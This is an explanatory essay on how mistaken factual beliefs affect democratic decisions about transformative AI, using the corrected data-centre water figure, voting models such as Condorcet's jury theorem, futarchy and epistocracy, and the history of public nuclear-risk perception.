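# Mistaken beliefs and democratic decisions about transformative AI

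## How beliefs enter a democratic decision about AI

People vote on artificial intelligence (AI) in local ballots, elect legislators who write laws about it, tell pollsters what they think of it and live under agencies that regulate it. What they want done depends partly on their beliefs about what AI systems are, how fast they will improve and what harm they do, and many of those beliefs are wrong. Political theorists have long argued about how well a democracy can decide when its voters have the facts wrong. The question matters more for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did, because the mistakes could be correspondingly large.

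A small example concerns the water used by data centres, the buildings full of servers where companies train and run AI models. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in her book *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google proposed near Santiago, Chile, could need over a thousand times as much water as the whole local population (WIRED, 2025). After a reader, Andy Masley, questioned the number, Hao (2025) traced the error to a Chilean government document that gave residents' water use in litres instead of cubic metres, which are 1,000 times larger. By her corrected figure, the data centre could need roughly as much water as the local population.

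Suppose a voter in an Ohio town read the first edition, assumed that the data centre planned down the road would use just as much water, and voted to ban it. Her belief was false, but it may not have decided her vote. She may also dislike the noise, expect higher electricity bills, distrust the developer or want less AI in the world, and any one of these might have been enough.

### Facts, preferences and what a correction changes

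A policy choice depends on both *factual beliefs*, which evidence can show to be true or false, and *preferences* about what ought to happen. For example, a decision about a data centre may depend on both an estimate that it will use as much water as the town and a preference for keeping the town's water for homes and farms. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1957) included both in his account of rational voting, in which each citizen votes for the party he *believes* will bring him more *benefits* than any other.

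Some invented scores illustrate when correcting a false belief changes a vote. Suppose the Ohio voter gives the project +4 for jobs and tax revenue, −1 for noise, −2 for power bills and, based on the false figure, −4 for water. The total is −3, so she opposes it. With a true figure, she might score water at only −0.5, which would raise the total to +0.5 and lead her to support the project. Her neighbour gives the same scores, except that he lives closer and scores noise at −3. The correction raises his total from −5 to −1.5, but he still votes no, so the false belief they shared decided only her vote.

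How many real opponents resemble the neighbour? The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), a University of Virginia survey of more than 3,200 American adults, found that close to 80% of both supporters and opponents said they had weighed all five factors on the researchers' list. People readily agree with reasons listed in a survey, so this probably overstates how many factors they weighed. When opponents explained their views in their own words, "water" was one of the most common words they used.

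Experiments are a better guide. Clark and Halsey (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, told 2,247 registered voters how much water and electricity a Microsoft data centre in Iowa used in one month. A random third saw only those figures. Another third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic swimming pools or supply seven golf courses for a month, and the rest got a similar comparison for the electricity. More than 60% opposed a local data centre, and the comparisons made little difference. But the Ohio voter needs a false figure corrected, and this experiment only tested putting figures in context.

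The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), an advocacy group's poll, reached a much more hopeful conclusion about whether facts change minds. It told 1,008 registered voters that modern data centres recycle water much as car washes do, and 33% said this made them more supportive, while 13% said less. But these voters were reporting their own shift after one favourable sentence, and someone can feel more supportive and still vote no. Clark and Halsey's randomised comparison therefore deserves more weight. Neither study shows what happens when people learn that a number they relied on was a thousand times too large.

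Another ground for opposition may be AI itself. Virginia's researchers also ran an experiment comparing data centres with warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills. They concluded, in the National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), that people judge those other facilities on their pros and cons but judge a data centre by what they think of the AI industry. If so, most of the opposition would remain after the water figure was corrected. Other evidence counts against this reading. In the Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, data centres scored .51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support), between petrochemical plants at .37 and car factories at .57, which suggests that people treat them like any other industrial site. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*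 describes a 12-point rise in local opposition since March, a period in which expectations of AI hardly changed. In a March 2026 Gallup poll reported by The Washington Times (2026), half of opponents mentioned local resources and only 14% mentioned a negative view of AI.

### Four routes from belief to policy

Voters' beliefs reach policy through direct votes, the choice of representatives, politicians' reading of polls, and delegation to agencies and experts. These routes differ in how directly a voter's mistaken belief can affect the law.

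In a direct vote, very little filters voters' beliefs before they become law. The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 voters in ten American states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40. A belief about water can go straight into the legal text. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban Them* (2026), whose title overstates the results, describes a Kansas measure that bans for ten years any data centre using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and that only another public vote can reverse. If a threshold like that is based on a wrong number, no committee checks it before it takes effect. Any filtering comes after the vote, as state law in many cases protects approvals that a developer already holds.

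In a direct vote, voters also have to form beliefs about what the measure would do. California's Proposition 45, a plan to speed up environmental review for infrastructure, never mentions data centres. According to CalMatters' *How Prop. 45 could reshape California’s fight over data centers* (2026), four environmental law scholars thought its wording could cover them, while an industry coalition and the legislature's lawyers, in a memo, said it did not. A voter could have had every fact about water and power right and still not have known how to vote.

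Electing representatives adds people who can check voters' beliefs. A legislator can ask for the source of a figure, a committee can call witnesses, and a governor can veto a bill. A voter's error may also have no effect on the election, because each candidate holds many positions and data centres may have little *salience*, the weight an issue carries when voters choose between candidates. This protection weakens as salience rises, and candidates for federal office helped make data centres a national issue in 2026, as Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026) noted. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *The Logic of Collective Belief*, doubts that representatives filter out many errors. He argues that competition for office pushes politicians to act on voters' errors and also selects politicians who sincerely share them. But in Cato Unbound's *The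 Myth of the Rational Voter* (2006), an essay previewing his book of that name, he observes that officials can usually depart moderately from what voters want without losing their seats.

Between elections politicians read polls, which can pass on voters' mistaken beliefs and can also mislead politicians about what voters think. A poll that records opposition to a policy doesn't necessarily show the beliefs behind it. In *Do Americans Believe Banning Data Centers Will Lower Electricity Prices?*, written for the think tank Third Way, Becker and Sagatelova (2026) measured beliefs and preferences separately. Of 1,000 registered voters, 48% believed that a temporary halt to data centre construction would lower electricity prices. When told that developers would reimburse communities for water and electricity, 43% supported new data centres and 41% opposed them. Virginia's researchers attached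 no such condition when they asked in June about a data centre in the respondent's own area, and about two thirds were opposed. The dates and samples also differ, so the condition explains only some of the gap. Conditions like this can also be misreported. In *What's in It for Me?*, Sagatelova and Becker (2026) restated their March result as support for data centres that use *no* water, which is a much stronger condition than reimbursement.

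Delegating decisions to agencies and experts should filter out mistaken beliefs most effectively, because agency staff have the time and the duty to measure things. Caplan's example is monetary policy, which the American public has largely left to professional economists. But agencies also have their own missions, which can bias them. The Kansas Department of Commerce's *Data Center Myth-Busting Reference Guide* (2026) sorts local worries into "myths" and "facts", with cautions where a worry is partly true. It may well be right on many points, but the department isn't neutral, because its job is to attract business. Experts can also introduce errors. The thousandfold water figure began as a wrong unit in a government document, and it took an outsider to catch it.

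### What one vote is worth

Downs argues, in a passage that DBx (2017) reprinted on the blog Cafe Hayek, that voters don't check for themselves because one vote has little effect among so many. A voter benefits from a well-informed electorate whether or not he is informed, and he can't create one alone, so he stays uninformed, which is called *rational ignorance*, and leaves the work to others, who reason the same way.

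If *p* is the chance that one vote decides the result and *B* is what the right result is worth to the voter, her vote is worth *p* × *B* to her. A crude value for *B* is $10,000, the median one-off tax rebate for which non-supporters in the Virginia survey said they would accept a local data centre. It is crude because 22% of them wanted more than $1 million. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who offers a proof that *p* can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters in a single-level election that isn't a foregone conclusion. He assumes only that the probability distribution over possible vote shares has a single peak.

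In a town of 5,000 voters, then, the vote is worth about $2. Checking the water figure is worth less, because it helps only if it turns a wrong vote into a right one. If the chance of that is one in ten, an evening spent reading the environmental report is worth about 20 cents to the voter. A vote in a national election is worth far less. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) estimated that an average American had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. With the same $10,000 stake, that makes a vote worth about a sixtieth of a cent. In the four states where a vote was most likely to be decisive, the chance was about 1 in 10 million, which makes it worth about a tenth of a cent.

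This changes if the voter cares about her neighbours. If all 5,000 stand to gain $10,000 each, the total is $50 million, and a 1 in 5,000 chance of securing it is worth $10,000. Ord points out that the size of the electorate cancels. A voter who values a dollar for a neighbour as much as one cent for herself would value her vote at about $100 and the evening's reading at about $10, which is no longer absurd. So rational ignorance depends heavily on voters being selfish, but Caplan himself thinks they mostly support whatever they believe is best for society.

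Caplan's own theory starts from the complaint that people who haven't bothered to learn about politics should be agnostic about it, but instead hold confident beliefs and get angry when someone contradicts them. He calls this *rational irrationality*. Some beliefs are pleasant to hold, and people indulge in them more when being wrong does them less harm. Misjudging the effects of heavy drinking can ruin your life, whereas misjudging immigration does you almost no personal harm. Since the same beliefs appeal to many people, their errors point in the same direction and don't cancel out when the votes are counted. This also violates an assumption of Condorcet's jury theorem, a result on the reliability of majorities. Caplan likens the problem to pollution, which is harmless from one person and serious from millions. He argues from a strongly pro-market position and would prefer to leave fewer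 questions to voters.

The theory requires voters to have some sense of how little their votes count, yet many of them turn out and avoid "wasting" a vote on a minor party, as if it might decide the result. The two theories do predict different responses from the Ohio voter. If she is merely ignorant, she should change her view when given a correct figure she didn't have to look for. If she benefits from holding the belief, she will resist the correction. Clark and Halsey's result fits the second prediction, but it fits equally well with opposition that never depended on water. Plain distrust could also produce it. Most of the 100 swing voters in Sagatelova and Becker's focus group found the congressional testimony of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, unpersuasive, and it is hardly irrational to discount a seller's claims about his own product.

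### Speed, inexperience and divided experts

After a data centre has run for a year, someone can check its water use by reading the meter, but transformative AI may not allow a similar check. If AI changes quickly, beliefs that were true when people formed them go out of date, and so do laws. Clark and Halsey's survey of December 2025 still used consumption figures from July 2022, and the Kansas measure fixes its threshold for ten years. Rapid change also makes filters that need time, such as courts, committees and agency reviews, less effective.

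Much of what voters do well is *retrospective voting*, judging officials by what has already happened, but no electorate has yet judged a government on how it handled an AI-driven change on the scale of the industrial revolution. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, Masley raises the reasonable but speculative worry that political instincts learned before AI may prove about as useful as Aristotle would have been in the industrial revolution.

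Disagreement among experts is the biggest problem for the idea of a mistaken voter, because it means that some of what people would like to call "the facts" is unsettled. An agency can't correct the public on a point that its own advisers dispute, and a politician can find a qualified person to support almost any position.

### What counts as mistaken

This section calls a belief mistaken when it conflicts with a measured fact. Where no measurement exists, we can say only that the public's belief differs from expert judgement. Caplan also compares public beliefs with measured facts and expert judgement, but he trusts the experts more. In one survey he cites, 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two biggest areas of the federal budget, against 14% for Social Security, which the budget accounts show is wrong. In another, 47% of non-economists called "too many immigrants" a major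 reason why the economy wasn't doing better, while 80% of economists said it was no reason at all. Caplan counts this as public error too, because he presumes experts are right when they disagree with laymen, though he grants that they have been wrong before. He also found that most of the gap between economists and the public remained after adjusting for income, job security and party. His presumption is reasonable for a profession that largely agrees and has a record to examine, but it is much weaker for forecasts about AI.

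The water dispute involves both kinds of question. The thousandfold figure was mistaken. The corrected one is open to argument, because Hao divided the most water that Google's data centre could draw, 5.33 billion litres a year, by what residents used in 2019, 5.10 billion. Masley, in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, puts the ratio at about 0.22. Hao replies that there isn't strong scientific agreement on a discount to the maximum, and that operators can ask for larger permits later. Both ratios are estimates for a proposed building, so a voter who believes either one isn't mistaken in the strict sense. Nor are the 48% who thought a construction pause would lower electricity prices, since that is a forecast. A voter can't be mistaken about a question that splits experts, but she can be mistaken about the split, for instance by believing that nearly all experts agree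 when a survey of them shows otherwise.

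## When a majority is more accurate than its members, and when it is less

Some questions about AI have a right answer that voters can miss, such as whether a data centre would use more water than the town around it. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet worked out how often a majority would get a question like this right. His *jury theorem* deals with two options, one of which is correct whatever the voters think. It assumes that every voter has the same chance, *p*, of choosing correctly. It also assumes that their errors are independent, so that learning that one voter is wrong gives you no clue about the next. With an odd number of voters, *n*, the majority is right with probability

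$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^{k}\,(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly *k* voters are right, and the sum covers every *k* large enough to be a majority.

If each voter is right 55% of the time, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 99.9%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* likens the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more often you toss it, the more likely it is that most tosses come up "correct". If the coin is biased the other way, adding voters makes the majority less accurate. When each voter is right only 45% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 16% of the time and a majority of 1,001 about 0.1%.

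### Voters who share their mistakes

A secret ballot stops voters from copying a neighbour's vote, but it doesn't make them independent, because two people who never meet can still have read the same article. Everyone who trusted the first edition of Hao's book would have believed the same thousandfold error, even though they voted separately.

Statisticians have a rough way to measure how much correlated errors weaken a majority. Let *r* be the correlation between any two voters being right, where 0 means that they err independently and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. Then *n* voters provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With *r* = 0.1, 1,001 voters count for 1,001/101, or about ten. If each is right 55% of the time, their majority is right about 63% of the time, compared with 99.9% if they erred independently. Adding voters hardly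 helps, because the formula levels off at 1/*r*, so a million voters would also count for about ten.

Suppose everyone relies on the same sources, which are sound on two thirds of questions and misleading on the rest. Each voter is right 65% of the time when the sources are sound and 35% of the time when they mislead, or 55% overall. In a very large electorate, the majority is almost always right when the sources are sound and almost always wrong when they mislead. It is therefore right about two thirds of the time, and adding more voters can't raise its accuracy above that.

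The philosophers Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general result that, under assumptions they consider defensible, large crowds do better than small groups but remain fallible. They point out that this gives education and discussion a purpose, whereas in Condorcet's version a big enough crowd whose members are right 51% of the time is almost certain to be right without either.

If we consider only cases in which voters face the same evidence, their remaining errors might well be independent, as the original theorem assumes. But in some of those cases the evidence is misleading, and each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, so the theorem's other assumption fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. It also says that the existing evidence may not settle the question, which would limit the accuracy of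 even flawless reasoners. If nobody now has the information that would show when transformative AI will arrive, asking more people won't produce it.

Shared sources also complicate a popular defence of uninformed voters. In *Democracy, Participation, and Information* (2019), the philosopher Thomas Christiano accepts that between 30% and 60% of Americans get basic questions about politics wrong. But he observes that people do no better on questions about what is in their food or how their machines work, and they still manage to eat and drive because they rely on cues from others who know. He thinks voters can rely on such cues too.

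That is a good defence of the individual voter, but relying on shortcuts can make the majority less accurate. Suppose 1,001 independent voters, each right 55% of the time, all start following one newspaper that is right 80% of the time. Each voter becomes better informed, but the majority's accuracy falls from 99.9% to 80%. If the voters divided evenly among five equally accurate, independent newspapers, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. Christiano says what matters is whether a society is organised so that its shortcuts tend to be good, but the number of independent shortcuts matters too.

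### The miracle of aggregation

The *miracle of aggregation* is the argument that a majority can be right even though most voters know little about most issues, because a small informed minority can be enough. Suppose 10% of voters know the right answer and the other 90% choose at random between two answers. The random votes split about evenly, so the right answer gets 10% + 45% = 55% of the vote on average, and among 1,001 voters it wins more than 99.9% of the time. The uninformed can even lean slightly the wrong way. If each of them is right with probability *q*, the right answer's expected share of the vote is 0.1 + 0.9*q*, which is more than half as long as *q* is above 44.4%.

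The informed voters can be outvoted if the rest lean more strongly toward the wrong answer. If the other 90% are right only 40% of the time, the right answer gets 46% of the vote on average, and in an electorate of 1,001 it almost always loses. The informed would then have to make up more than a sixth of the electorate to win. If the rest were right only 30% of the time, the informed would have to make up more than two sevenths.

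Caplan argues against democracy on the grounds that voters' errors often lean this strongly in one direction. His survey figures on the federal budget are good evidence that errors don't cancel, since people guessing at random wouldn't have named foreign aid about three times as often as Social Security. The figures are weaker evidence that majorities choose bad policies. Someone who overestimates the foreign aid budget may also have other reasons for wanting to cut it, just as the Ohio voter's neighbour had reasons other than water.

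The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro were more hopeful in *The Rational Public*. They argued that although individuals' answers to pollsters are erratic, the opinion of the public as a whole is stable and changes sensibly in response to events. But stability alone doesn't show that the public is right. Polls of a thousand people would give nearly the same result each time even if nine respondents in ten answered by tossing a coin, and they would also be stable if everyone kept making the same mistake.

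Sensible changes in public opinion are better evidence of its accuracy. A thermometer that reads five degrees too high still shows when the weather turns warmer, and a public that misjudges the level of a danger may still notice that it has grown. Public opinion would then be a useful guide to whether AI needs more regulation than last year, but a poor guide to the right number of gallons in a ballot measure.

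### Whether diversity can make up for ability

The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a large and varied group has an advantage over a few able people because its members think in different ways. She draws on a 2004 theorem by the social scientists Lu Hong and Scott Page about people who take turns improving a solution. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example, which we can illustrate with four drafts of an AI law, A, B, C and D, worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points.

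Anna can turn draft A into B and draft C into D, but she can't see how to improve B. Ben can only turn B into C. If each starts from a draft picked at random, Anna ends up with 75 points on average and Ben with about 69, so Anna is the better drafter. But when she starts from A, she gets stuck at B, and so would ten copies of her. Together, Anna and Ben can go from A to B to C to D, so they always finish with D, the best law, whichever draft they start from.

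Hong and Page generalised this to large groups drawn from a pool of problem-solvers, and summed it up as "diversity trumps ability". The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the theorem is trivial. She imagines six types of problem-solver, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a group that includes all six types. Picking the best 50 results from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly produce 50 copies of the single best type. The first group wins because it includes that type and the other five, but real hiring committees and electorates never choose among identical people.

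Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which solvers searched for the highest of 2,000 values. Ten solvers picked at random from 6,840 did better than the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result, and on Hong and Page's own measure, one random group scored 131 for diversity, against 120 for the best performers. But when she assembled groups with the greatest possible diversity, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she attributes the random groups' success to randomness rather than diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017), a reply in the journal *Critical Review*, rejects her criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to whether the theorem is valid. It concedes, however, that her point about randomness has considerable value for democratic theory. That point matters particularly to Landemore, because she wants randomly chosen citizens to deliberate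 on policy.

The dispute over clones can obscure two assumptions that make the result a poor guide to a public with mistaken beliefs: every solver agrees on which draft is better, and no solver ever makes a draft worse. These assumptions rule out conflicting aims and harmful errors, which are what we wanted to know about. As Romaniega notes, they even imply that the random group always reaches the correct answer unanimously. The example of Anna and Ben does support a narrower claim, that similar experts can all get stuck in the same place, which is a good reason to vary who sits on a committee.

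### Giving more power to people who know more

If most voters are wrong in the same direction, decisions might be more accurate if informed people had more votes or decided alone. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends this kind of system, an *epistocracy*, in *Against Democracy*. By the formulas above, whether it improves accuracy depends partly on how correlated people's errors are. If 11 experts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 92% of the time. That is less accurate than the majority of 1,001 independent voters who are each right 55% of the time, which is right 99.9% of the time. If *r* is 0.1 in both groups, the experts' majority is right roughly 85% of the time and the voters' about 63%. Experts' errors may well be more correlated than this, since they train in the same departments and read the same journals, but even a single expert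 who is right 70% of the time would be more accurate than the majority of these correlated voters.

The comparison assumes that we can identify the people who are right 70% of the time. The philosopher David Estlund, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, grants that some people are more competent than others but denies that we can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. He thinks anyone excluded from the decision could therefore rightly object to being ruled by them. Knowing more also doesn't by itself give someone authority. Your doctor may know better than you what you should have for dinner, for example, but she has no right to decide it for you. Estlund's argument is a reason to include everyone in the decision even at some loss of accuracy.

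Southern American states once used literacy tests, nominally a check on voters' competence, to keep Black citizens and many poor whites from voting. Christiano cites the economic historian Gavin Wright, who found that Black disenfranchisement after Reconstruction cost both groups much of their school funding, and that the money returned fairly soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965. Christiano adds that democracies rarely fight one another, protect human rights better than other systems and avoid famines. He says self-described epistocracies have generally done much worse.

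Wealth and stable institutions may explain some of this as much as voting does. The schools are still useful evidence, because the people who lost the vote also lost funding, and testing their knowledge would not have shown the official who set the budget what they needed. The evidence is less relevant to predicting how fast AI will advance, because being affected by the outcome doesn't help anyone predict it.

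### Correcting mistakes after the vote

So far, each vote has been a single attempt at the right answer. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, building on John Dewey, defends democracy as a way of learning, in which citizens try a policy, see what it does and change it if it fails. This process can work even if voters are very inaccurate. Suppose a majority picks the wrong policy 60% of the time, but at each later election voters recognize and reverse half of the remaining mistakes. After three later elections, only 7.5% of the policies are still wrong, provided voters don't also reject ones that work.

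The learning depends on people noticing the harm, tracing it to the policy and being able to undo it. A town that bans a data centre can watch its tax receipts and vote again. If a mistake about transformative AI were irreversible, later elections would not help, and this electorate would be left with its original 40%.

An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute draws a different lesson from Dewey. It argues that people form their views and interests in lasting groups, and it criticises treating democracy as a way of adding up the opinions of separate individuals. One of its examples is the debate over a new algorithm for allocating donated kidneys in the United States. Doctors and scientists dominated at first but later had to include patients and donor families, and the participants took a decade to reach a compromise most could accept. The case shows that people without technical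 training can help to settle a technical rule when they have a direct stake in it and enough time. A rule for an AI model might be obsolete long before such a process ended. Lasting groups can also make errors harder to correct, and the essay concedes that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis gain power.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The jury theorem applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and a choice that depends partly on preferences may not have one. This suggests letting the public decide on aims and someone better informed judge the facts. Two proposals divide decisions like this in very different ways.

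In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that speculators then determine which policies would raise it. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". A bill requiring outside safety tests for powerful AI models, for example, would have two markets. In the first, traders buy and sell a contract that pays according to the level of the welfare measure in ten years, and they get their money back if the bill fails. In the second, they trade the same contract but get their money back if the bill passes. The bill becomes law if the welfare level predicted by prices in the first market is clearly higher than in the second, such as 104 compared with 101.

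Hanson prefers markets to a panel of experts because experts in power might serve themselves, and would eventually stop being the people who know most. A market needs no official list of experts. People who know little either realize this and stay out, or lose money until they leave. He cites evidence that orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts and that betting markets beat opinion polls at predicting American elections. This is a respectable record, but mostly on questions that could be settled within months.

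In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight objects that conditional markets measure correlation, but a government needs to know what a policy would cause. Suppose a government will halt AI training only if it has secret evidence of danger. If there is danger, national welfare will be 50 with a halt and 40 without one. If there is no danger, it will be 90. Traders who understand this will price welfare at 50 if there is a halt and 90 if there isn't. These prices make a halt appear to lower welfare by 40 points, even though halting when there is danger would raise it by 10.

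Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Dynomight imagines a market with contracts on two coins. The organisers will flip the coin with the more expensive contract, pay each holder $1 if it lands heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but traders will pay more for B if they expect to learn which kind of coin it is before the market closes. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse and they will get their money back, and if it always lands heads, they are sure to win.

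Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that prices go wrong in cases like these, but attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price and before someone decides. He proposes letting people with inside information trade, announcing when the decision will be made only shortly beforehand, and splitting an open-ended choice into a series of dated ones that each include the option to wait. He also cites Bolton Bailey's trial of the coin market, in which traders bid coin B far above coin A but the prices were sound by the close.

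Hanson's remedy of betting on policies seems to suit a decision with a fixed date and no secrets. AI policy involves many secrets, often held by the companies that a law would regulate, and the remedy would have those companies' employees betting on the law. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) also cites a result by Othman and Sandholm that in certain decision markets, a fully informed trader with no stake in the policy can profit by getting a worse option chosen. Markets also have trouble estimating the risk of catastrophe, because a trader who correctly bets on the end of civilisation can't collect the winnings.

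Even if the prices were perfect, someone would still have to determine what had happened. In Hanson's longer paper, *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, agencies with enough independence and monitoring to deter corruption measure national welfare, and courts can strike down some changes to how it is defined. These agencies would have great power over what counts as a fact. If AI took over half of all paid work, for example, they would have to decide whether a person living on a government payment was unemployed, retired or at leisure, and that decision could change measured welfare by more than the policy did.

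Existing markets already have this difficulty. *Prediction Laundering* (2026), a study of the betting site Polymarket, describes how outsiders come to see only a percentage, which they take for neutral knowledge, and not users' value judgements or disputes over the site's governance. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) raises a similar concern about futarchy in blockchain organisations, where a few parties might set a market's terms even if the members approve them in a routine vote.

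### Citizens choose the aims, experts find the means

Christiano's proposal has the state answer the factual questions instead of gamblers. Citizens choose society's aims and the trade-offs between them, and officials, helped by experts, work out how to achieve them. He leaves the aims to citizens because nobody can say who is best at choosing them in a way that a divided public would accept, though he doesn't think everyone is equally good at it. People do generally accept that some know more about hydrology. The Ohio town might vote that its farms must have enough water in a dry year and that household power bills may rise by no more than $5 a month. Engineers would then determine whether the data centre met both conditions. In *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture*, Ivanković writes that the purpose of bringing in experts is to reduce how much citizens have to know.

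Christiano himself thinks this is incomplete. People don't have much control over the state if they can't tell whether it is pursuing the aims they set. To tell, they need factual knowledge, so the problem of rational ignorance returns. That knowledge is also unequally spread, because some jobs keep people informed about politics and others don't. He hopes to narrow the gap by giving workers more say in how firms are run, through unions or direct participation, so that more people pick up political information at work. That might help a warehouse worker judge a law on automation, but it would help her less in judging whether a laboratory had tested a model properly.

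Aims and facts are also hard to separate in practice. A voter can't sensibly decide how much economic growth to give up for safer AI unless she has some idea how much safer AI would become. She depends on the experts whose work she is supposed to direct for that estimate, and they can influence her choice just by deciding which options to present.

The Chilean water dispute shows that a measurement can involve a value judgement. A hydrologist could estimate the data centre's maximum and likely water use, but choosing which figure to compare with the town's supply means deciding how cautious to be. Under Christiano's scheme the residents would make that decision, which they could do only if someone told them about both figures.

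## Nuclear power: referendums and a risk the public ranked differently from experts

Governments and voters have been making decisions about nuclear power for half a century, long enough to see the harm some of those decisions did and how long it took to undo them. Psychologists also recorded, early on, what people believed about the dangers of nuclear power.

The best-known record is *Rating the Risks* (1979), in which the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups to rank thirty activities and technologies by risk. Three groups came from Eugene, Oregon: 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 students, and 25 members of the Active Club (a business and professional club). The fourth was 15 professional risk assessors from around the country. Each participant scored the least risky item 10 and the rest in proportion, so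 a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.

League members and students ranked nuclear power first, ahead of handguns and cars. The Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts twentieth. The lay groups agreed with one another on much else, rating motorcycles very risky and power mowers fairly safe. The experts saw more danger in surgery, swimming and X-rays than the lay groups did. These were small groups, mostly from one university town, and the experts included a lawyer, an economist and a geographer, so they were not a panel of nuclear engineers. The rankings are better evidence of how people judge risk than of what Americans as a whole thought.

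### Estimating deaths

League members and students both estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than any other item on the list. The researchers compared the risk scores with technical estimates of annual deaths, which they could find for 25 of the thirty items. The experts' scores followed these estimates closely, with a correlation of .92, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the lay groups' correlations were between .50 and .62.

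Lay people didn't know the death figures very well either. In an experiment described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students and League members learned that 50,000 Americans died each year in motor accidents, and then estimated the deaths from 40 other causes. They usually knew which causes were common and which were rare, but they overestimated deaths from the rare ones and badly underestimated deaths from the common ones. They estimated that tornadoes killed 564 people a year, when the true figure was about 100, and that strokes killed about 7,100, when the true figure was about 209,000.

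Dramatic deaths are easier to remember, and newspapers report them more often. In two newspapers on opposite coasts, articles about homicide outnumbered articles about disease by about three to one, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of deaths from each cause rose with the number the papers reported, even after the researchers adjusted for how common the cause was. Slovic and colleagues caution that editors may also print what people already think is important. Reading both newspapers would have helped very little. The numbers of deaths they reported from each cause had a correlation of .97, so they were far from the independent sources that would make a majority reliable.

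The estimates also depended heavily on the wording of the question. When people estimated how many of every 100,000 influenza patients die, their average answer was 393. Others, told that 80 million Americans catch influenza in a normal year, estimated that 4,800 of them die, which is only 6 per 100,000. A pollster could therefore report that the public greatly overestimates or greatly underestimates a danger, depending on the question.

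### Disaster and dread

League members and students ranked nuclear power first, even though they expected so few deaths from it in an average year, partly because they were thinking about a bad year. The researchers had asked them how many times more people would die than in an average year if next year were disastrous. Almost 40% of respondents gave answers implying more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power, and more than 25% implied at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment from 1975, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of happening in a given year. That death toll leaves out later deaths from cancer, so the gap between the respondents' estimates and the study's was somewhat smaller than it appears.

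Even very pessimistic beliefs about accidents don't fully explain the ranking. Many opponents of nuclear power expected a serious accident within their lifetimes that could kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. An opponent who expected a million deaths once every 50 years was expecting an average of 20,000 a year, well below the 50,000 on American roads. If she cared only about average deaths, she should have ranked cars as riskier than nuclear power.

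The researchers therefore asked all four groups to rate each item on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and how much they dread it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst extreme on all nine. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them familiar and much less dreadful. Slovic and colleagues suspect that people view nuclear power more negatively because they associate it with nuclear weapons.

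Four measures together predicted the League members' and students' risk scores almost perfectly: their ratings of dread, their ratings of how likely a mishap was to kill, and their estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. The experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. The experts seem to have used "risky" to mean that something killed many people each year, whereas the lay groups meant something broader.

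### An error or a different standard

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein regards most of the gap as error. In *Laws of Fear*, he argues that people who imagine a vivid disaster react to how bad it would be and largely neglect how unlikely it is. They also overlook the dangers of alternatives, such as smoke from a coal plant. He would therefore give considerable authority to agencies that weigh costs against benefits and have some protection from sudden public alarm. He accepts that people may reasonably care about more than the number of deaths, such as whether the victims had any choice, but he wants them to have the facts right first.

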